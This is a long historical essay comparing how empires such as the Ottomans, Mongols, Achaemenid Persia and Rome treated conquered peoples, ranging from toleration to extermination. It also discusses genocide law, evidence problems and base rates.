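# How dominant powers have treated subject peoples: toleration, assimilation and extermination

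## What can a dominant power do with the people it rules, and how can cases be compared?

Strong states have conquered weaker peoples on every inhabited continent and treated them in very different ways. Some taxed the conquered but left their religion and law alone. Others closed temples and schools, drove whole populations over a border, or killed them.

A dominant power is a state, empire or armed group strong enough to impose its terms on another people without serious risk of defeat by them. A subject people is a group with its own identity that lives under a dominant power it did not choose. This was an ordinary condition for most of recorded history. Burbank and Cooper observe in *Empires in World History* that most people have lived in political units that did not claim to represent a single people. The Ottoman Empire lasted six hundred years, and a succession of Chinese dynasties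 claimed an imperial inheritance for more than two thousand, while the present world of nation-states dates only from the decades after 1945. Violence was fundamental to building and running these empires. But once a conquest was over, rulers wanted revenue from it, and they could not tax people they had killed or scattered.

### The range of policies

Toleration means letting a subject people keep practices that the ruler dislikes or thinks inferior, usually on unequal terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* uses the word for conditional acceptance of things one considers wrong but still bearable, so a ruler with no objection to a custom is not tolerating it. In *Between Domination and Justice*, the philosopher Rainer Forst describes a "permission conception" of toleration. He finds it in the Edict of Nantes of 1598, by which the king of France permitted Protestants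 to live in his Catholic kingdom but kept the power to cancel that permission.

Most conquerors also needed help to govern. Crooks and Parsons, in *Empires, bureaucracy and the paradox of power*, ask how so few imperial officials managed to govern such large populations. They did so largely through intermediaries, members of the subject people who helped the ruler tax and govern the rest. Burbank and Cooper (2012), in *The Empire Effect*, note that rulers sometimes chose an existing elite with something to gain, and sometimes people who had been marginal before the conquest and saw an advantage in serving the victor. (They also count settlers and officials from the home country as intermediaries.) Indirect rule was cheap because a chief or bishop already had authority and local knowledge, but it was risky because he also had a following and interests of his own. A French administrator in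 the African interior might think of himself as king of the backcountry, yet he could do little without chiefs, guards and translators, and this dependence gave conquered peoples one of their few kinds of leverage.

Assimilation is policy meant to make a subject people adopt the ruler's language, religion or way of life. Rulers can encourage it with rewards, as when Roman citizenship, Roman courts and a very large market drew in ambitious provincials. They can also use force. The political scientist Meghan Garrity, whose work the Schar School (2024) summarized, lists bans on languages, the closing of schools and cultural institutions, the destruction of religious sites and forced conversion as methods of coercive assimilation. Some scholars group these methods with the gentler ones, while others count them as a way of eliminating a group because they aim to remove its identity.

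Expulsion drives a people out of the ruler's territory, and deportation moves them by force within it. Expulsion can be hard to distinguish from wartime flight. In *The Dark Side of Nation-States*, the historian Philipp Ther writes that war refugees usually expect to go home, and that their flight becomes ethnic cleansing when the authorities refuse to let them back because of their nationality. Ther also finds that by far the most common form of ethnic cleansing was resettlement under an agreement between states, which its supporters preferred to call "exchange" or "transfer". In *Eliminationist Politics*, Garrity and Mylonas (2026) show that explanations of the compulsory population exchange between Greece and Turkey in 1923 depend on how it is classified. For example, a historian who treats it as two governments getting rid of their minorities will look for causes in Athens and Ankara,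 while one who treats it as a diplomatic settlement will look at the negotiators.

Extermination, the most extreme treatment, means killing a people or destroying their means of life in order to end the group's existence, either in one place or altogether. Mageli (2024), in *Annihilation of racial and ethnic groups*, distinguishes expulsion from annihilation but warns that expulsion can become annihilation, as when soldiers march a population into a desert and give it no food.

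Rulers rarely applied one policy everywhere. The Ottoman sultans worked with the leaders of each religious community and did not try to absorb or destroy those communities. But they also took boys from Christian villages in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained them in the palace as administrators and commanders. In the mid-twentieth century, France governed citizens in Guadeloupe and "subjects" in its newer African and Asian colonies. In its protectorates a king or sultan remained sovereign on paper, and in Algeria only some inhabitants were citizens. The United States assimilated European immigrants while, for much of the same period, it excluded or exterminated indigenous peoples. Whether the French or the American state was tolerant is therefore too broad a question. The useful unit of comparison is one power's treatment of one people over a stated period.

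### Keeping difference or removing it

Burbank and Cooper (2011), in *The Persistence of Empires*, sort these policies by the ruler's attitude to difference. Some rulers treated the variety of peoples and customs in their empires as normal and useful. They made a separate arrangement with the elite of each community, and those elites had strong ties to the ruler but weak ties to one another, which presumably made it harder for them to unite. The Mongol khans, the clearest example, sheltered Buddhism, Confucianism, Christianity and Islam, and saw the variety of their subjects as a sign of their realm's grandeur. Other rulers drew a strict boundary between insiders, whom they regarded as all alike, and "barbarians" outside, and tried to eliminate the difference by forced assimilation, expulsion, extermination or some mixture of these.

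Burbank and Cooper present these as ideal types. The Ottomans and Russians combined the two. European governments in Africa wavered between remaking Africans on a European model and governing through African chiefs. Their confidence in their own civilization encouraged the first, but the second was what they could manage. Colonial rule in Africa matched its official description only in a few places, such as mining regions, big cities and areas of white settlement.

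The contrast between preserving differences and homogenizing is a good guide to what a ruler wanted, but a poorer guide to how the subject people fared. The Mongols protected religions and also terrorized populations into submission. Rulers who preserved differences usually preserved a hierarchy too, and Burbank and Cooper include hierarchy in their definition of empire. Subject peoples also fared very differently under homogenizing powers. Burbank and Cooper write that both Rome and the United States, as it expanded across the continent, tended to homogenize. But a Gaul of good family could become a Roman citizen, with a standing that no tolerated outsider enjoyed, whereas most of the indigenous nations of North America lost their land and many of their people. A comparison of outcomes therefore has to start with what the conquered still had afterwards.

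### Four tests of room

Four tests of room serve for that comparison. Did the subject people keep:

1. their lives;
2. their land or homes;
3. their religion, language and law;
4. a say in their collective future?

An invented case shows why the first is not enough. A kingdom annexes a mountain valley where 40,000 people, the Oren, herd sheep, tend their own shrines and take their disputes to a council of elders. The army meets no resistance and kills nobody. Over the next twenty years, the land office grants the pastures to settlers and moves the Oren into company housing beside a mine. The schools teach only the kingdom's language, the governor closes the shrines, and royal judges replace the elders. The governor answers to the capital, where no Oren has a vote or an audience. A census at the end of this period counts 43,000 Oren.

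The Oren pass the first test and fail the other three. A historian who counted only deaths would find nothing to record and might even note that the population had grown. Yet in another two generations the Oren may no longer exist as a people, even though their grandchildren are alive and working as miners.

In real cases, the answers are mostly partial. If the governor had kept the elders on as judges and tax collectors, the Oren would have retained some of their law and a little of their say. A people can also fare badly on one test and well on another, since an army may kill half a city during a siege and then let the survivors worship as before under their own priests. The answers also depend on the date chosen and on which members of the people are considered. A chief who collects the ruler's taxes can have much more say than the farmers who pay them.

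### Genocide and mass killing

Lawyers work with a narrower concept. Under the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948), genocide means any of five acts when the perpetrator intends to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. The acts are:

- killing members of the group;
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
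- deliberately inflicting conditions of life calculated to bring about the group's physical destruction;
- imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group;
- forcibly transferring its children to another group.

Only the first act on the list requires killing. The list omits attacks on culture, although Raphael Lemkin, the jurist who coined the word "genocide", wanted the Convention to cover "cultural genocide". Closing the Oren shrines would therefore not count as genocide, but giving Oren children to settler families would if the kingdom did it to destroy the Oren as a group.

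The term "mass killing" depends on the number of people killed and does not require proof of intent to destroy a group. The Early Warning Project, a forecasting programme at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, records a mass killing when an armed group's deliberate actions kill at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians within a year, and the killers appear to see the victims as members of a particular group. The victims' group can be a political party, a social class or the residents of a district.

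Genocide and mass killing therefore overlap only in part. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, carried out mass killing on any definition. In 2018 a special tribunal convicted surviving leaders of genocide, but only against two minorities, the Vietnamese and the Muslim Cham. As *Legal Constraints in the Interpretation of Genocide* explains, the genocide charges left out the majority of the victims. Most of those were Khmer like their killers, who regarded them as political or class enemies, and the Convention does not protect political groups or classes. Conversely, a power that deliberately wiped out a people of 800 would commit genocide, but the death toll would be below the threshold for a mass killing.

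Intent makes the legal question hard, as a case about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in western Myanmar, shows. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges of the International Court of Justice examined the acts and the intent separately. They ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide during a military operation in 2017, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026), and accepted evidence that its forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya. That is ten times the threshold for a mass killing. It was the first time the court had found a state guilty of committing genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the six dissenters had no doubt that the army had committed serious violations, but they thought that a wish to drive the Rohingya out, or to punish them collectively, could reasonably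 explain what the soldiers did.

Both sides applied the same rule. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, explains that an intent to destroy must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but it need not be the perpetrator's only intent, since a government can intend both to remove a people and to destroy them. Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), notes that the court again demanded "fully conclusive" evidence, and considers this practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt. The lack of a genocide verdict is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone meant to destroy a people. Historians can and do reach conclusions on weaker evidence than a court needs.

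### Problems of evidence

A people who fail all four tests leave few sources. If they had no writing, or if their archives burned, the surviving sources come mostly from the conquerors. The court in the Myanmar case had to consider the destruction of Rohingya villages, the new infrastructure that replaced them, and Myanmar's failure to co-operate. But more than 700,000 Rohingya had escaped to Bangladesh, where they could testify, and two United Nations investigations had already collected evidence. Most peoples destroyed in earlier centuries had no such witnesses or investigations. Historians know far more about communities that lived on for generations under a ruler who kept tax registers, and this alone may make the past look milder than it was.

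Conquerors sometimes inflated death tolls to frighten the next city or impress the public at home, and chroniclers on the losing side sometimes did so to convey the scale of a disaster. Julius Caesar claimed that the two Germanic peoples his army attacked in 55 BCE numbered 430,000, a figure few modern historians believe. Modern governments tend to hide the deaths they cause because they have more to fear from publicity.

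Even careful counts of deaths in present-day wars can differ widely, so a single number from a medieval chronicle deserves very little trust. Good Judgment Open's *Early Warning Project Question Resolutions* compares two figures for the civil war in South Sudan over the twelve months from October 2017. One dataset gave 497 civilian deaths, and a separate study gave 23,922 deaths in all. Some of the gap exists because the larger figure was not limited to civilians. But the smaller figure is below the threshold for a mass killing, and the larger one is far above it.

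Disease also makes it hard to tell which deaths a policy caused. The Early Warning Project excludes deaths from infectious disease and from the unanticipated effects of policy, but includes deaths from measures meant to coerce civilians, such as forced labour, forced relocation and forced starvation, if the perpetrators could reasonably have expected many people to die. This rule is sensible but often impossible to apply to the past. In the Americas after 1492, smallpox and measles struck peoples whom the colonizers were also uprooting and putting to work. A hungry labourer in a crowded settlement may die of an infection he would have survived at home, and any burial register will give the infection as the cause. Historians can therefore agree on roughly how far a population fell but disagree widely about how much of the fall to blame on policy.

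### Why famous cases do not give a frequency

Even with better sources, a list of well-known conquests would not give a base rate, the frequency of an outcome within a defined set of cases. Burbank and Cooper say they studied only empires whose histories were distinctive and influential. That is a fair way to write a history of empire, but it can't show how often the strong destroy the weak. Suppose a historian writes up 20 conquests because they are famous, and 8 of them, or 40 per cent, ended in extermination. If there were 1,000 conquests in all, and 12 of the other 980 ended the same way, the true rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. A list of famous cases can also understate the rate, if many small peoples vanished without anyone recording it.

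Systematic counts help, but they have limits. The Early Warning Project's *Why we assess risks of mass killing rather than genocide* cites the political scientist Barbara Harff, who found only 36 cases worldwide between 1955 and 1997, even after widening the definition of genocide to include political victims. So few cases provide little data for a statistical model, which is one reason the project's forecasters count mass killings instead. For practical reasons, the project also leaves out foreign occupations and wars between states, so its count misses much of what "conquest" ordinarily means.

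Thirty-six is only a numerator. Anyone who wants a rate, including the writers on advanced AI who draw on this history, has to decide which powers and peoples belong in the denominator before looking at what happened to them. The French empire of 1950 could count as one case or as several dozen, and the rate would change accordingly.

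## Why did the Ottomans and other empires let conquered peoples keep their religion and law?

The Ottoman sultans ruled Christians for some six centuries, and for the first two centuries most of their subjects were Christian. Yörük's *XVI. Yüzyılın İkinci Yarısında Osmanlı İmparatorluğu'nda Yaşayan Gayrimüslimlerin Nüfusu*, a study of the empire's non-Muslims, cites figures from tax surveys of the 1520s. Of 1,040,457 registered households in the European provinces, 824,613 were Christian, 4,061 Jewish and 211,783 Muslim. In Anatolia, 800,762 of 872,610 households were Muslim. With about four non-Muslim households for every Muslim one in the Balkans, the sultans would have found it hard to close the churches there. But they also left churches open in Anatolia, where only about one household in twelve was Christian, so the number of Christians can't be the whole explanation.

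### What each side got

Ottoman policy rested on the *dhimma*, a contract in Islamic law that set the conditions under which non-Muslims could live under a Muslim ruler and practise their religion. Braude (2014), in *Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire*, traces the dhimma partly to theology. Muslims held that Jews and Christians had received the same revelation as Muhammad but had garbled it as they passed it down, so persecuting them systematically would have meant attacking part of Islam's own history. The Arab armies of the seventh century had also conquered far too many people to convert them all, and the older empires of the region had a tradition of letting religious minorities run their own affairs.

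In principle, only Jews, Christians and an obscure third group, the Sabians, could have such a contract, while polytheists had to choose between conversion and death. But Muslim rulers came to govern the Zoroastrians of Persia, and later the Hindus of India, who were too numerous to be forced to make this choice. The rulers therefore stretched the label "Sabian" to cover them.

After the conquest, the first change in a Christian village was often who collected the taxes. The Ottomans tended to keep the existing dues at first and introduce the poll tax, the *cizye*, later. Able-bodied men between 14 and 75 owed it, at separate rates for the rich, the middling and the poor. Clergy, the sick and men without work were exempt, and in the countryside the head of a household usually made one payment for everyone in it. In return, the sultan protected the village and let it keep its priest and its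 own rules on marriage, divorce and inheritance.

The treasury needed very few people to collect this money. A register of 1571 lists 221 collection districts in the Balkans and part of Anatolia, most with a steward and a clerk from the sultan's household cavalry. Yörük counts 364 of these cavalrymen, plus about twenty men from other palace corps, for some 877,000 households that owed the poll tax. Each man therefore covered more than 2,000 households on average, and the collectors presumably depended on local people who knew who lived where. Some Christians provided services instead. Nearly 49,000 households of Vlachs, a largely pastoral people, owed a separate due in place of the poll tax, and Vlachs joined raids, repaired bridges and kept the roads safe.

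A bishop paid the sultan tribute in exchange for a charter that confirmed his office and territory, and clerks in the finance department kept the records. Ueno (2025), in *Purifying Istanbul*, reports that recent historians see the early Orthodox patriarchs of the capital as little more than revenue collectors. The office was still worth having, because once the Ottomans held Constantinople, they had an interest in supporting its patriarch's claim to authority over all the Orthodox in the empire. Greeks also came to hold the patriarchates of Alexandria and Jerusalem. A Slav who wanted high office in the church had to adopt Greek language and culture and become a monk. Many Slav and Arab Christians therefore lived under both the sultan's officials and the Greek clergy.

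It isn't clear how much the communal courts mattered. Christians and Jews had their own courts but often used the sharia courts, which heard cases from everybody. Historians can't say how often, because the communal courts left fewer records. Braude concludes that legal autonomy may have had little practical effect. The evidence is also consistent with autonomy having mattered more, since being able to choose between two courts gave people more freedom than having only one.

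### The burdens

Non-Muslims were protected but had a lower status than Muslims. The rules the Ottomans inherited allowed Christians and Jews to repair old churches and synagogues but not to build new ones, and these buildings had to be lower than the mosques. The rules also banned church bells and public religious processions. Sultans decreed which colours and fabrics non-Muslims could wear, but enforced these decrees unevenly. In a sharia court, a Christian's testimony did not normally count against a Muslim. Non-Muslim merchants also paid higher customs duties than Muslim merchants.

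The poll tax that subjects paid for protection could also rise. Ursinus (2012) reports in *The Transformation of the Ottoman Fiscal Regime* that during the seventy years of worst inflation, around the turn of the seventeenth century, the tax rate usually rose more slowly than prices. But over a full century it seems to have outpaced them, by anything from a little to a factor of two. By the mid-seventeenth century the treasury often sold private contractors the right to collect the tax.

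Two other burdens fell outside the dhimma, and Braude considers them more important to Ottoman rule than any arrangement between sultans and bishops. One was *sürgün*, the forced transfer of populations. In the fourteenth century the Ottomans moved Christians from the Balkans to Anatolia and Muslims in the other direction, hoping to make the Balkans Turkish as earlier migrations had made Anatolia. They failed, mainly because they had too few migrants and the Orthodox Church was stronger in the Balkans. After 1453 they used the same method to repopulate their new capital. They brought Greeks from Euboea, Jews from Salonica and Armenians from Ankara, but also Muslim Turks from Aksaray and Karaman, so the policy was no longer aimed at Christians and Jews as such. The people who were moved still experienced it as a disaster, because they lost land, shops and long-established communities and had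 no assurance that they would survive the journey.

The other was the *devshirme*, the levy of Christian boys, which began in the late fourteenth century after the attempt to remake the Balkan population had failed. Agents toured mainly Slav and Albanian villages and took perhaps one youth in forty. The boys had to convert, but they entered a privileged class that paid no taxes, and a few rose very high. Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, born an Orthodox Serb, served three sultans as grand vizier, and according to some accounts he revived the Serbian patriarchate and gave it to a relative. Muslims in Bosnia were allowed to volunteer and were keen to do so.

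Braude argues from this that the system reduced the subjects' alienation from their rulers. It may have for families with a son at court. But Christian families had no right to refuse, and one grand vizier's success is little evidence of how the parents of boys who died as foot soldiers felt. The levy also broke Islamic law, which forbids the forced conversion of Christians and Jews living in settled Muslim territory. The Genocide Convention lists the forcible transfer of children among the acts that can constitute genocide, although the sultans wanted loyal servants and gave no sign of wanting to destroy the villages that supplied them.

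### The dispute over the millets

For much of the twentieth century, historians described these arrangements as a "millet system", in which each millet was an officially recognized religious community. Ueno (2025), in *Burying the Millet System*, traces the idea to Alford Carleton, who proposed it in 1937, and H.A.R. Gibb and Harold Bowen, who popularized it twenty years later. In their version, after taking Constantinople in 1453, Mehmed II put all Orthodox Christians under the city's patriarch. An Armenian patriarch and a chief rabbi received similar powers over their own peoples, and the system lasted until the twentieth century. The story was also believed outside universities, and Orthodox History's *The Donation of Mehmet* says its writer had always thought it obviously true.

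Braude argued in 1982 that the traditional account of the millet system was a later invention projected backwards. By 1453 the Ottomans had ruled Christians for almost 150 years and had encouraged local bishops to act independently of a patriarch who lived under their Byzantine enemy. Constantinople had no Armenian patriarchate to recognize, and the main Armenian church centres lay outside the empire. The chief rabbi's authority probably stopped at the edge of the city, and the office did not outlast the arrival of large numbers of Jews from Spain and Portugal. Braude describes a series of arrangements, rather than a system, that varied with time and place.

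In Ueno's chronology, the government mostly wanted money from the churches until the late seventeenth century and had no particular wish to strengthen their leaders. It then began to build up the Orthodox and Armenian patriarchs as a barrier to Catholic missionaries. From the mid-nineteenth century it tried to control the clergy, whom it had come to see as a possible pretext for foreign intervention. The word "millet" was also less official than historians supposed. Osaka Metropolitan University (2026), announcing new work by Ueno, reports that in Ottoman documents it loosely meant a group with a supposed common origin and culture. Its use for non-Muslims grew from about 1805 because they had taken it up as a term for a modern nation.

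The sociologist Karen Barkey defends a looser version. *The Ottoman Millet System*, which she wrote with George Gavrilis, describes a millet system as the result of a series of ad hoc negotiations with the heads of the communities. Barkey thus concedes much of Braude's case about origins. The remaining dispute is mainly about how early the bargains became regular and how far they reached beyond the capital. In *Outline for a Discussion on Toleration*, Barkey (2015) writes that Mehmed II made the initial agreements and later sultans periodically renewed them, whereas Braude doubts that any grant to Armenian or Jewish leaders in Istanbul gave them authority throughout the empire.

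The main facts of toleration are still true despite the criticism. Christians and Jews worshipped, married and inherited under their own rules, and they paid a special tax. But the criticism does refute the idea that they had a constitution, a fixed grant of self-government that a community could hold the sultan to. A village in Serbia in 1550 kept its customs because officials had found no reason to interfere with them, which gave it less security than a fixed grant would have.

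### Was toleration simply cheap?

The usual explanation is that rulers tolerate other religions because persecution costs more. Suppose 10,000 Christian households in a province each pay 50 coins a year in poll tax, and governing them through bishops and village headmen costs 100,000 coins a year. The treasury keeps 400,000. Then the governor bans Christianity. Three thousand households convert and stop owing the tax, 2,000 flee, and the other 5,000 still pay but need a garrison, which raises the cost of governing to 200,000. The treasury now keeps 50,000, and the governor has lost the clergy who helped him keep order.

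If this explanation is right, rulers will persecute groups they think dangerous and protect those that pay taxes and have no foreign protector. The Ottomans largely did this. They persecuted Shi'a Muslims, whom they suspected of siding with the rival Safavid dynasty in Iran. Orthodox Christians seemed much safer, because Catholic crusaders had captured Constantinople in 1204 and few descendants of the victims would welcome another crusade.

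The Ottoman government needed non-Muslim clergy as intermediaries even during the Greek revolt of the 1820s, when it no longer trusted the Orthodox. In 1823 members of the Janissary corps, the sultan's infantry, asked Mahmud II to expel or massacre the Orthodox and Armenians of Istanbul, who according to Ueno were almost half the city's people. Mahmud agreed that no Orthodox Christian could be trusted, and his government had already executed a number of prominent Greeks, but he refused. His government wanted to register the population and introduce internal passports. Muslim officials could not verify who the non-Muslims were, so the government made the clergy vouch for them.

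When the Safavids took power in Iran in 1501, Shi'a were a minority. The Safavids forced all their Muslim subjects to adopt their own form of Shi'ism, and it worked so well that Iran is still Shi'a today. Evidently, a ruler could persecute even a majority. Braude points out that the dhimma didn't protect rival Muslim sects, which suggests that law and doctrine affected whom a ruler would consider persecuting, before weighing how hard it would be. But law and doctrine constrained rulers only loosely, as the devshirme shows.

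Achaemenid Persia, which ruled from the Aegean to the Indus between about 550 and 330 BCE, fits the cost explanation fairly well. After Cyrus took Babylon in 539 BCE, his scribes wrote on a clay cylinder that the Babylonian god Marduk had chosen him, and that he had returned the images of other gods to their temples and their peoples to their homes. The cylinder was royal publicity in an old Babylonian style. According to the biblical Book of Ezra, Cyrus also let exiled Judeans return and rebuild the temple in Jerusalem. Persian governors collected tribute and mostly left local priests and laws in place, but this toleration depended on obedience. After the Greek city of Miletus revolted, the Persians captured it in 494 BCE. Herodotus writes that they killed most of the men, burned the nearby sanctuary at Didyma and deported the survivors to the Persian Gulf.

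Rome shows that the same interest in revenue could lead to a different policy. Burbank and Cooper describe Rome's distinctive invention as a citizenship that it could extend to people far from the city. In 212 CE the emperor Caracalla gave it to nearly all free inhabitants of the empire. The historian Cassius Dio, who lived under Caracalla and disliked him, thought the real purpose was money, because citizens paid taxes that foreigners did not, including one on inheritances. Rome could therefore gain taxpayers by making its subjects citizens, whereas the Ottomans lost a poll-tax payer when a Christian converted to Islam. The cost of rule may explain why a conqueror avoids an expensive fight with his subjects, but whether he keeps them separate or absorbs them depends partly on which groups owe taxes.

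Roman accommodation also had limits. Emperors suppressed the Druids of Gaul. After destroying the Jerusalem temple in 70 CE, Rome let Jews keep practising their religion but redirected their temple tax to the temple of Jupiter in Rome. Burbank and Cooper add that Rome demanded more uniformity once Christianity became the state religion in the fourth century, long after the empire had learned to govern pagans and Jews cheaply.

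### Did any of them value the difference?

Barkey distinguishes toleration as mere restraint from a fuller kind, in which the ruler thinks each group brings something valuable, and she finds both among the Ottomans. Her main example is Süleyman the Magnificent, who ruled from 1520 to 1566. When asked whether he should exterminate the Jews as usurers, he supposedly pointed to a vase of flowers and said that each colour and shape added to the beauty of the others.

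The story is weak evidence, because Barkey takes it from a study of a German traveller's view of the empire, and the words may not be Süleyman's. In the same account, Süleyman explains that the various nations add to the wealth and reputation of his kingdom, which is the kind of reason an owner has for looking after his property. The Mongol khans' pride in the variety of their subjects was similar. Cyrus's praise of Marduk also served his interests, since he needed to persuade the Babylonians.

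There is better evidence of appreciation below the level of the rulers. Barkey describes how Sufi dervishes, Muslim mystics who settled in the Balkans during the conquest, drew Christians into their own unorthodox movements. Over time, Muslims and Christians shared sacred places and grew sympathetic to each other's traditions. None of this required an order from the sultan. Rulers may also have had mixed motives that we can't separate using documents. Believing that Christians had a corrupted version of the truth is at least a kind of respect, though only for the part of Christianity that resembles Islam. There is little evidence here that any of these rulers would have protected a people's way of life if doing so had seriously harmed his own interests.

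### The Ottoman case on the four tests

The answers below cover Orthodox Christians in the Balkans from the Ottoman conquest to about 1700. The empire's later treatment of Armenians, which ended in genocide, needs to be judged separately.

Most conquered people kept their lives once the fighting was over, but the conquest itself was brutal. According to *The Ottoman Conquest of the Balkans*, decades of raids usually wore down a territory's population and trade before its final annexation, and great waves of refugees fled. Afterwards the tax registers show a large and stable Christian population, with about 829,000 non-Muslim households in the Balkans in the 1520s and 835,000 in 1571. That is surprisingly little growth for a period in which the number of households in Anatolia rose by more than half and the empire gained territory in Europe. Yörük attributes the rising Muslim share in the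 Balkans mainly to settlement and partly to conversion. The registers also left out many people who owed no tax, so they aren't enough to explain the small increase.

Most conquered peoples also kept their land. Peasants went on working family farms whose status often dated from before the conquest, but the sultan sometimes moved communities by decree.

Orthodox Christians fared well in religion, language and law by the standards of the time. For most of Ottoman history no government seriously tried to make them speak Turkish, and their church outlasted the empire. But they were still treated as inferiors, and the boys taken in the levy lost their religion.

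Orthodox Christians had very little say in governing the Ottoman Empire. They lost their own states, and although a bishop could petition the sultan, officials could easily ignore him. Christians could become rich, and from the eighteenth century a few advised on foreign policy, but before then the surest way for a Balkan villager to gain a voice in government was to convert to Islam.

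## How could the Mongols protect every religion and also destroy whole cities?

Christians in thirteenth-century Iran lived on better terms under the Mongols than Balkan Christians later did under the Ottomans. They paid no special poll tax, rang their church bells and built new churches in mainly Muslim towns such as Tabriz. *The Mongols and the Islamic World* (Jackson, 2017) describes how Muslims lost rank, coming down to the level of Christians and Jews. Yet in 1221 an earlier generation of Mongols had killed almost everybody in the Iranian cities of Merv and Nishapur. The Mongols' belief that Heaven had given them the world helps to explain both policies, although much of the killing was also a calculated way to win sieges.

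### Tax exemption in return for prayer

Chinggis Khan (often spelled Genghis) united the peoples of the Mongolian steppe in 1206. By 1279 his descendants ruled from Korea to the Black Sea, in several states that often fought one another. Throughout this territory they issued decrees, in nearly identical wording, that freed clergy from taxes. In *Validation by Holiness or Sovereignty*, Atwood compares a decree of 1314 for a Daoist temple in China with one of 1357 for Aleksey, the head of the Russian church. In both, the ruler invokes Heaven or God, cites the example of Chinggis Khan, and orders officials to leave the clergy's land, gardens and mills alone. In return, the clergy must pray for the khan.

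The exemptions began with Chinggis Khan's interest in particular holy men. In 1219 one of his generals recommended two Chinese Buddhist monks, and Chinggis decreed that they "truly are men who pray to Heaven" and should have food, clothing and freedom from harassment. Four years later he exempted a Daoist master, Qiu Chuji, and all his disciples. This exemption did not distinguish Daoists from Buddhists, so the Daoists used it to take over Buddhist temples. Probably because of this quarrel, Ögedei, who became the next khan in 1229, divided the exempt clergy into four religions: Buddhism, Christianity, Daoism and Islam.

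In the eighteenth century, Edward Gibbon compared Chinggis Khan's religious laws to those of John Locke. The idea is still popular, and the subtitle of a 2016 book, reviewed in The Gospel Coalition's *Did Genghis Khan Invent Religious Freedom?*, credits him with giving us religious freedom. The historian David Morgan thought the khans were mostly indifferent to religion and felt they might as well have everyone praying for them, since any religion might be right. Atwood rejects both views and argues that the Mongols had a political theology in which the four religions prayed to one God, who listened to upright people in any of them and showed his favour through victory and wealth in this world. The khan Möngke told a Franciscan visitor that God had given mankind several paths, as he had given the hand several fingers.

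The exclusions are Atwood's best evidence. Jews could worship freely, but their clergy at first had to pay taxes, which is odd if the khans believed in equal freedom or didn't care about religion. Atwood argues that this was because Jews had no state, and so lacked the worldly success that the Mongols took as proof of Heaven's favour. Or the khans may have seen less to gain from a small community. The Nizari Ismailis, a Muslim sect with mountain fortresses in Iran, fared far worse. They had assassinated Mongol commanders and sheltered people fleeing Mongol taxes. Möngke banned the sect, and after its fortresses fell the Mongols killed anyone who refused to give up the faith.

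The Mongols let Muslims worship freely before they gave them tax exemptions, and for a simpler reason. The last ruler of the Kashgar region, in what is now western China, had forced Muslim clerics to change their religion or their dress. When the Mongols invaded in about 1217, a herald announced that everyone should follow their own creed. Atwood thinks they did this to get the local people to accept their rule, which resembles the cost-of-rule explanation for the Ottomans. Brack (2022), in *Chinggisid pluralism and religious competition*, likewise argues that Inner Asian traditions of ruling diverse peoples can't explain Mongol tolerance on their own.

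### Customs the khans banned

The khans also imposed some steppe customs on their subjects. Mongols killed an animal by opening its breast and squeezing the vital organs, while Muslims cut its throat. The khans at times forbade the Muslim method. They forbade washing in running water, which Muslims did before prayer. Two Persian historians tell a story in which Ögedei and his stricter brother come upon a Muslim washing in a stream. Ögedei has a silver ingot put in the water overnight and tells the man to say he was looking for it. The story is meant to illustrate Ögedei's mercy, but it also shows that the man expected to be killed for washing.

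Qubilai, who ruled China, imposed the harshest ban in 1280, after visiting Muslim merchants refused to eat the meat at his court. He made it a capital offence to slaughter animals by cutting their throats, banned circumcision, and promised freedom to slaves who informed on their masters. His edict quoted Chinggis Khan as telling Muslims, "You are our slaves, yet do not eat our food." Jackson suspects that Qubilai mainly wanted to reassure his Chinese subjects, who resented the number of Muslims in high office. He counts seven years of oppression. Enforcement was patchy elsewhere. In Iran, the evidence for such bans comes from the decades before 1265, and the bans would have been hard to enforce where few Mongol troops were stationed. Even so, a Muslim cleric's tax exemption did not guarantee that his congregation could live by Islamic law.

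### The ultimatum

The Mongols believed that Heaven had given the world to Chinggis Khan's family, so they regarded any people who would not submit as rebels. Praying for the khan showed that a priest accepted this claim, while a city that shut its gates was rejecting it. According to the Persian historian Juwaynī, Chinggis told the people of Bukhara in 1220 that he was God's punishment for their sins. Some scholars doubt that he made the speech, but Atwood cites a second Persian historian who attributes the same idea to one of Chinggis's followers.

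The invasion of Iran and Central Asia began as revenge against the Khwarazmian empire, which ruled the region and whose officials had murdered Chinggis Khan's envoys. Jackson compares the fates of different cities and finds something like a scale of penalties. A town that yielded promptly usually saved its people in exchange for money, horses and clothing. Often it also had to supply young men, whom the Mongols used as human shields at the next siege, and few of them can have come home. If the Mongols had to storm a town, they generally killed the men, enslaved the women and children, and deported the craftsmen. They were most thorough when a town had rebelled after submitting, or when its defenders had killed an envoy or a prince. Muslim rulers in the region followed roughly the same rules of war. The Khwarazmian shah had massacred the people of Samarkand in about 1212.

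Those who submitted to the Mongols usually had to pay more than once. The city of Hamadan bought its safety with money, clothes and horses, and the Mongols left a governor there to collect more. When the inhabitants could raise nothing further, they killed the governor. The Mongols came back in 1221, ignored an offer to surrender, and slaughtered the population.

In Merv, a party that included the city's leading cleric sent the Mongols an offer of submission, but a rival party seized control, killed the cleric and helped a neighbouring town to revolt. When Chinggis's son Tolui took Merv in 1221, his troops killed everyone except the craftsmen. The Mongols punished cities as units, so people who had wanted to submit were killed with the rest.

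Nishapur had submitted and then rebelled, and a son-in-law of Chinggis Khan died attacking it. According to *Mongol invasion of Khorasan*, its people tried to surrender when Tolui arrived in April 1221, but he refused every offer because of that death. The son-in-law's widow presided over the massacre. The soldiers killed even the cats and dogs, but spared 400 craftsmen.

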